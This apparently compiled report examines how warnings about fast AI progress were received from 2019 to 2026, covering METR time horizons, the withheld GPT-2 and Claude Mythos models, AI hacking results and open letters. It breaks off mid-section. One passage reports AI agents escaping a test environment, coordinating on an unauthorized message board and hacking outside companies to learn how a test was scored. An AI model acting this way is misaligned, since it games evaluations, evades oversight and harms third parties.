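# Alarm About Runaway AI Progress, 2019–2026: How Warnings Were Received and What They Predict

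## What counts as panic, and what it would mean for it to track progress

Since 2019 researchers, company heads and campaigners have repeatedly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing faster than anyone can control it. The fear itself is much older. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected machines to end up in charge of people, and within ten years another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would follow aims of their own and that nobody would be able to stop them, as Veiga recalls in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). For decades nobody had a machine on which to test either prediction, but such machines now exist, and many of the people who warn about them also build them. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell is amazed that most of the warnings of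 possible extinction come from the chief executives of the top AI companies.

### The machines, the tests and the main actors

Most of the argument concerns large language models. These are very large statistical programs that developers train on text to predict what comes next in a passage, then train further to answer questions and write computer code. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or the means to run programs, to work through a job step by step. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models.

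Three companies make most of the frontier models in this history: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is an independent group that measures what the models can do and what risks they pose. The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning nonprofit, best known for a 2023 open letter that asked the companies to pause.

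A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI systems. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model the code of a real software project and a real bug report, then checks whether the model's fix works and passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, models went from low single-digit scores on SWE-bench to near the maximum in two years. Once the best models all score close to the maximum, a benchmark can no longer measure progress, and scores that level off may mean only that the problems have become too easy.

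METR addresses this problem with the time horizon, which expresses ability in hours of human work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each AI agent six times on each of the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

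A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The horizon also does not cover everything a person does in two hours, because METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained. The people METR uses for comparison are closer to new hires or freelancers than to someone who knows the project well. The test has too few hard tasks to measure the longest horizons, and METR regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

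### Warning, alarm and panic

A warning is a public claim, by a named person or group, that AI progress is dangerous or out of control. Alarm is the level of worry in a population, which researchers gauge from polls, press coverage or calls for action. Panic is alarm out of proportion to the evidence available at the time. Warnings don't always cause alarm, and people can become alarmed without hearing one, for example because they fear losing their jobs.

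The main difficulty in identifying a panic is showing that the alarm is "out of proportion". The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five indicators of a moral panic in 1994, which *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of fake news, lists as concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. A well-founded fear can show all of these except disproportion, since people facing a real danger may be worried, angry and in agreement, and their worry may rise and fall with the news. Showing disproportion requires an independent estimate of the danger, and there is no agreed estimate for loss of control over AI. Veiga reports no consensus on the likelihood of catastrophe, and notes that the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which more than 100 independent experts helped to shape, describes the risk as "unusually ambiguous". Hindsight can't fully settle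 whether a fear was disproportionate, because a fear that came to nothing may still have been reasonable when people held it.

In public argument, people mostly use the word "panic" to dismiss warnings about AI. Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year by critics of the warnings, describes an "AI panic" that reached a peak and then fell. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes hysteria and a self-reinforcing cycle of warnings that companies and commentators exploit for attention. Social scientists call roughly this an availability cascade, in which a belief spreads because people repeat it, whether or not it is true. A commentary in Scientific American accuses corporate labs of using terms such as "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future) to distract regulators from harms already under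 way. RealClearWorld (2026) criticizes two widely read warnings from February 2026 for never explaining how the catastrophe would happen.

These complaints about repetition, self-interest and vagueness are separate, and each may be fair. But none of them shows that the alarm is disproportionate, because a warning with all three faults can still be correct.

Some of the people warning about AI have recently adopted the word "panic" themselves. The Dutch writer Rutger Bregman used to agree with the sceptics, but in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026) he explains that their failed predictions changed his mind. On the strict definition, his title contradicts itself, since nobody *should* feel alarm out of proportion to the evidence. He argues that very great alarm is now proportionate. Readers can therefore tell the writer's side from the word "panic" in a headline more reliably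 than they can tell the state of the evidence.

### Three claims inside the no-brakes claim

The no-brakes claim is that AI progress is fast, that it speeds itself up, and that nobody can or will slow it. People tend to assert all three parts together, and Anthropic's essay contains a version of each. But the parts require different evidence, and any one of them could be true while another is false.

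Speed is the simplest to check. One asks how quickly benchmark scores or time horizons rise.

Feedback is harder to establish because its supporters have to show both that progress is speeding up and that AI's contribution to AI research is the cause. More money or more computer chips could produce the same curve. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the essay, told Axios for *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that he saw signs of progress speeding up in the coming years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added outside evidence in November. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80% of the current acceleration.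 The uncertainty is large. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Even a real feedback loop may speed up progress only so far. If writing code takes up half the time of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that as AI wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck. After a speed-up of this kind, progress could settle at a new, higher rate. Runaway progress requires feedback strong enough to keep the acceleration going, and METR's researchers have begun to treat the question of whether it is that strong as a problem in economics.

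The part about brakes does not distinguish between "cannot" and "will not". In Noema, Russell describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. He argues that a company that held back its next system until it had solved the control problem would go out of business. Anthropic draws a similar distinction. It says that one lab could pause at once, but that this would mainly change who is in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped, which would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

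This is weaker than "nobody can". Russell himself wants governments to pull the brakes, as Forster (2026) reported from New Delhi, which makes sense only if they can. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, holds that people cannot prevent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) but can delay it, and proposes delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Most prominent warners, then, seem to believe only that no company can safely slow down alone and that nobody has yet made them all slow down together. That claim can be tested against the record of pauses, laws and agreements.

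### Steady growth and acceleration

"AI is speeding up" can describe two different curves. If a time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, it reaches H₀ × 2^(t/D) after t months. Growth is exponential but steady if D stays constant, and it accelerates if D shrinks.

Two hypothetical families of AI models both start with a horizon of one hour. Family A's horizon doubles every six months, while Family B's first doubling takes six months and the next three take five, four and three months.

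| Time horizon | Family A gets there in | Family B gets there in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | month 0 | month 0 |
| 2 hours | month 6 | month 6 |
| 4 hours | month 12 | month 11 |
| 8 hours | month 18 | month 15 |
| 16 hours | month 24 | month 18 |

Family A adds one hour in its first six months and eight hours in its fourth six months. Anyone living through that would feel things speeding up, although the rate of growth never changed. On a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical steps represent equal multiplications, A is a straight line and B bends upwards.

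Early on, the two are very hard to tell apart. At month 12, family A stands at four hours and family B at just under five, a gap smaller than the error in real measurements. METR (2026) put the horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, with a margin of error from 170 to 729 minutes. The same update gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 131 days for models since 2023. The shorter recent figure suggests acceleration, but it was 165 days before METR changed its set of tasks.

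Totals can also mislead because their growth can speed up even when no single company's does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the total revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2 times in a year, then 4.7, then an annualised 8. But OpenAI had been growing at roughly 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger share of it.

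### Three tests of tracking

Alarm tracks capability, meaning what AI systems can do, if the two agree in level, in timing and in content.

Under the level test, alarm tracks progress if it is higher when capability is higher. Alarm could pass this test by coincidence, because any two quantities that both rose between 2019 and 2026 would pass it, even if they were unrelated. A fall in alarm is more informative. If Techdirt is right that alarm dropped during 2024, it dropped while the models kept improving.

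The test of timing is whether alarm changes when capability does, for example after a marked advance rather than after a famous person signs a letter. A good warning should come early, so the test has to allow alarm to run ahead of capability as well as behind it. It also matters whose alarm is measured, because companies hold unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could support a story of one sudden jump and otherwise unchanged progress; in his view, only the internal models rule that story out. Employees could therefore be responding promptly to advances the public cannot see, and a poll of the public would miss that response.

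Alarm tracks progress in content if the abilities and harms that people feared are the ones that appeared. Fears that came to nothing and harms that nobody foresaw both count as errors. In Al Jazeera's *Why are experts sounding the alarm on AI risks?* (February 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, said that many theoretical risks, such as AI's use in cyberattacks, had become real within the past year. He also said that the psychological problems of people who grow attached to chatbots had surprised everyone.

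Alarm can easily be right in its level, content or timing without being right in all three. A 2019 warning about machine-written propaganda might identify the right harm but come years too early. The public might worry a little more each year as AI improves, but mostly about the wrong things.

None of the tests shows how much alarm the evidence justifies. Alarm could rise and fall with capability yet be far too great or far too small throughout, just as a thermometer that reads ten degrees too high still rises and falls with the temperature. Good tracking would only count against the idea that alarm is mere noise or fashion.

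### The main episodes, 2019–2026

- February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute's open letter asks labs to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months.
- May 2023: Researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
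- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models.
- April 2025: The scenario *AI 2027* describes a runaway race that ends in human extinction.
- February 2026: An essay by Matt Shumer and a resignation letter by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic draw wide attention.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and keeps it from general release.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself*.
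- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.
- 28 July 2026: AI company staff publish "Pacing the Frontier", which gathers more than 1,200 signatures, according to Fortune (2026).
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announces a pause in some of its work, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic in protest; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for the industry to slow down.
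- 5 November 2026: METR publishes its assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic.

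## Models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos in 2026

A company that withholds a finished model loses customers, at least for a while, so it gives up more than it would by signing an open letter. Withholding a model also attracts attention, and critics have twice called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer did the same again until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the same people were behind both decisions, as Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had signed the GPT-2 announcement.

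### What each company claimed and held back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented passages that stayed coherent for a page or more. It also acknowledged that a good sample usually took a few tries and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

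OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to cheaply mass-produce misleading news, impersonations, abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It therefore released only a small version and withheld the full model, training code and data. OpenAI called this an experiment, admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right, and expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model anyway. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* noted at the time that the slogan "too dangerous to release" spread through press coverage. The slogan doesn't appear in OpenAI's announcement.

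In May OpenAI switched to what it called staged release, publishing larger versions at intervals so researchers could study each one before the next came out.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. The full model scored only slightly higher than the next largest one, which made OpenAI more willing to publish it.

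Seven years later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, described a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. The company had already used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers to have similar models before long and warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

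Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had comparable tools. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic had no plans to release the model generally, but wanted to offer others of the same class once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

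The fear about Claude Mythos is easier to test than the fear about GPT-2, because an expert who knows where to look can usually determine whether a software flaw exists. Whether fake text does harm depends on propagandists, the sites that carry it and the people who read it.

### What outsiders could check

In February 2019 anyone could confirm that GPT-2 wrote fluently by reading OpenAI's samples and trying the small model, but nobody could point to a disinformation campaign that had used it. Within months, a student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University separately reproduced GPT-2. The Munich student decided against publishing, while the Brown group released its copy, partly to show that the model could be replicated.

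Anthropic offered stronger evidence but kept most of it secret. Its public examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The developers had repaired both. For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which hides the details but lets anyone confirm, once they are released, that the company had them in April. Scientific American reported that 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so readers had to take most of the claim on trust.

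One independent body, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the model and published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* shortly after the announcement. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

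The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

### Hype, secrecy and the case for caution

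Many AI researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 and began complaining within a day. Packt Hub collected several of their complaints from Twitter. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear, hyping work that other groups were also doing, and preventing anyone from reproducing it. Mark Riedl thought the research was good but said that withholding the model made it look more impressive and let the company talk about saving the world.

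The charge of hype is easily confused with the charge of closing off research, but secrecy makes results harder to check whatever its motive. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard set out the case for releasing GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but declined to say that OpenAI had been wrong. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model. It answered comparisons with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The engineer Chip Huyen, whose view The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalled in 2026, thought that staged release did little good for a model that others could copy so easily, but that it might set a useful precedent.

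Few security experts denied that Mythos Preview could hack, but they disagreed about how much of this ability was new. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that a large fraction of his colleagues saw "pretty much more of the same". Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointed out that Anthropic had already used very similar words when it credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected to Anthropic asking for trust while withholding its data.

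Others with no stake in Anthropic took its side. The independent developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Even before the announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, had noticed that AI-written bug reports had improved. They used to be so bad that they were funny, he said, until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched."

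German banks also consulted the authorities about the risks, and the Bank of England said that testing of AI risks had intensified. These reactions are only weak evidence that the model is dangerous. Swire observed that security chiefs and vendors have good reason to mention the worst case even if they privately expect something much milder, and Martin added that organizations rarely lose money by predicting disaster.

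### What became of the fake text

While releasing the models, OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The researchers found people discussing misuse, mostly for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry it out. These people seemed to understand little about the technology, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. The researchers attributed much of it to the press coverage, so the warning may have led some people to consider misusing the models.

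OpenAI's partners showed that the danger was at least possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got consistent propaganda for four ideologies. In a Cornell study, people found hand-picked fake news from the two largest versions of GPT-2 about as credible as real New York Times articles.

OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This does little to show that the original warning was wrong, because the company was judging its own decision after nine months, it could not monitor what governments or skilled criminals did in private, and the model it feared most was not publicly available for most of that time. The Decoder suggests another possible explanation for the lack of observed misuse, which is that alternatives to GPT-2 already existed by the time the full version came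 out. If so, the lack of observed misuse is also weak evidence that withholding the model worked.

Better models later gained the ability that OpenAI had worried about. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) gave Americans either real foreign propaganda or articles on the same themes by GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. About 24% of people who had read nothing agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47% of those who had read the real propaganda and 44% of those who had read GPT-3's articles.

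Persuading people in an experiment is much easier than swinging an election, because the experimenter supplies the readers. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases WIRED magazine had collected from that year's elections around the world. Half had no deceptive purpose, and they judged that people could have made fakes like the rest cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during 2024's major elections.

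These counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed, and the WIRED cases were mostly images, audio and video. Fluent machine-written text is harder to spot. In 2019 OpenAI's detector caught text from the full GPT-2 model about 95% of the time, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone. The 2024 record is therefore evidence against a large number of effective AI fakes, but a smaller, steady amount of machine-written text could have gone undetected. The ability described in the 2019 warning was real, but the warning came several years early, and harm on the scale people imagined has not yet appeared.

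### What became of the hacking claims

Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing, on 22 May, reported that partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. The figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, are more useful. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws there as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. More than a third of the ratings they checked were therefore too high, but they still confirmed 1,094 serious flaws.

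Repairs came much more slowly. Software maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Schneier found this suspicious. Anthropic had already said the number was low because the usual 90-day repair period had barely begun, some fixes probably went uncounted, and the maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overwhelmed. Some had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

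*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the best attempt to settle the argument about novelty. It separates two skills that most of the debate had lumped together. At exploiting known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

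The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organizations in May were 262% above the 2025 average, but those organizations were also spending far more on the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills, but Schneier's denial was about finding flaws, and he may well be right about that.

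Epoch AI also explained why some testers saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about equal to GPT-5.5. Partners later received a stronger version, which completed a second simulated attack that the model had been unable to finish in the AI Security Institute's first tests.

On 9 June Anthropic released a slightly better successor, Claude Mythos 5, though the US government made the company withdraw its two most advanced models for part of that summer. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus took the release as evidence against the original warning. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that the world had not ended, and that a model deemed too dangerous for the public in April was on sale two months later with some guardrails added. Anthropic had said from the start that it meant to release such models once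 they were safe enough, so the release doesn't by itself show bad faith. The timing is harder to justify, because only eighteen days earlier the company had written that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. By October it was offering its most capable models to security professionals in three tiers of access, with fewer restrictions for those who qualified.

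Outsiders could check one later result much more fully. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove that a website or message is genuine. Its designers had built it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review in a US government contest to choose new standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one researcher, not a specialist in this kind of cryptography, worked with Mythos Preview to find a much faster way to break it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. It cut the expected effort to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

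HAWK was not in use, so the discovery endangered no one. But *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that Anthropic published code demonstrating the attack and that HAWK's designers withdrew their proposal. That is much stronger confirmation than a company's own count of undisclosed flaws. Anthropic also described an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. Mythos Preview found it in a week, and two researchers took almost a month to confirm that it was correct.

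### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Anthropic had predicted in April that other models would soon have similar skills. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger take over almost any server running it. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security firm Calif had found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. A team at Wiz, Google's security company, independently found the flaws some weeks later, using models from both Google and OpenAI.

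Calif used only generally available models, so the prediction had come true within months, at least for finding flaws with expert help. Calif gave the model limited credit and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more. People had already come across one of the bugs without Calif or the model. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers knew about it.

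Word got out before the repairs were ready, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to break in first. European and British security agencies advised organizations to take systems offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that restricted access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Mass exploitation may have followed, since a new attack "ravages servers", according to Ferreira's headline of 4 November.

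In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. A few quiet days aren't enough to tell, because attackers may have been less able than people feared, or thousands of administrators may have secured their systems in time. GPT-2 raised the same problem. When people act on a warning and nothing terrible follows, the outcome looks much the same whether the warning was exaggerated or effective.

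### Did the mockery of 2019 carry over?

Marcus cited GPT-2 to dismiss the Mythos warning, accusing the people behind both of repeating the same "scare, hype, release" tactic for seven years. The Decoder recalled that the industry had scoffed in 2019, but argued that the Mythos warning deserved to be taken seriously because this time Anthropic had flaws to show. Willison conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but still thought the caution was justified.

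The available evidence doesn't show whether memories of the GPT-2 affair changed anyone's mind. Newport, Schneier and the maintainers of curl drew reasons for doubt from the models and the data, and could have held the same views without GPT-2. Marcus was already a well-known critic of the industry. Banks and governments, whose disbelief would have mattered most, took the 2026 warning seriously. To detect a cry-wolf effect, in which a false alarm makes people discount the next one, researchers would have to compare people who remembered the GPT-2 affair with similar people who had never heard of it.

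## Open letters, resignations and the reach of each warning

Tens of thousands of people have signed open letters about AI since 2023, and several researchers have gone further and resigned from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Many of these people gave similar warnings, but the size of their audiences varied widely. Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter drew about a million views on its first day in February 2026, while Jacob Coxon's posts that September drew more than 100 million overnight.

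### What the open letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its best model. The signatories asked all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a halt if the labs refused. They wanted the labs to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would audit. Over 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

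Some critics thought the letter exaggerated the danger, and others thought its demands were too weak. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors replied that the letter distracted from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction, declined to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

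Three years later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his own objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about research, but the labs could have agreed on rules and auditors in 2023 without better models to study, and Amodei now proposes both.

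In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Veiga, more than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The statement proposed no policy, so people who saw no point in a pause could also sign.

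The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Signatories included Bengio and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy.

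### The Hugging Face break-in and "Pacing the Frontier"

The next big letter followed an actual incident. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They had then hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and the AI model host Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the attack as an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

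METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Veiga reports that some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails beforehand, so the incident is weaker evidence about the products customers use. It's still evidence of a control failure, because nobody had asked the agents to attack those companies. OpenAI wasn't the only company whose models did this. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organizations during tests, and Meta reported a similar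 case in early August.

Altman said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". According to Axios, he later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for new abilities.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July and, unlike the earlier letters, came from people who work at AI companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324 a few days later.

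*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, shows that 533 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division. Ball, who had since joined OpenAI, also signed. The signatories included recruiters and sales staff, so the total is not a count of researchers.

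*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories of an open letter asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI supported the letter as a company, but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future". Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for preparing early, because pacing development would require cooperation between companies and eventually governments, and without groundwork they would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

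That argument works whether the danger is one year away or twenty. People who disagreed about how urgent the problem was could therefore sign the same letter, and the number of signatures doesn't measure how many signers wanted an immediate slowdown.

### People who warned alone

Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He told the New York Times that he used to think general AI was decades away but had shortened his estimate. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

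Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment until May 2024, when he resigned and wrote that safety at the company had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). By July 2026 he was at Anthropic, and he signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an employee there.

Mrinank Sharma led a team at Anthropic that worked on safeguards, including defences against AI-assisted biological attacks. He left on 9 February 2026 with a letter in which he wrote that the world was in peril. The letter had four footnotes and ended with a poem, and he planned to study poetry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked it as one of the wackiest letters its readers would ever see. Sharma explained in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected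 so many people to share the letter.

Not everyone who left Anthropic that winter did so in protest. Dylan Scandinaro, another safety researcher, warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" when he announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to VKTR. Two others left to start something new.

The week Sharma resigned, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published "Something Big Is Happening". He claimed that AI had crossed a threshold and could now help create better versions of itself, and he urged workers to start using it before it transformed their jobs. The essay reportedly drew more than 80 million views. Paulo Carvão wrote in Forbes that some of the advice was sound but that parts read like a sales pitch, because Shumer told readers to buy subscriptions to the best AI tools. Dan Milmo and Aisha Down recalled in the Guardian that he had once announced what he wrongly called the world's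 best open-source model.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's reply

Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

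The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described Coxon as having spent three years at Anthropic, but that period included his time at OpenAI. He had joined Anthropic only in July, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), so he was better placed to describe OpenAI.

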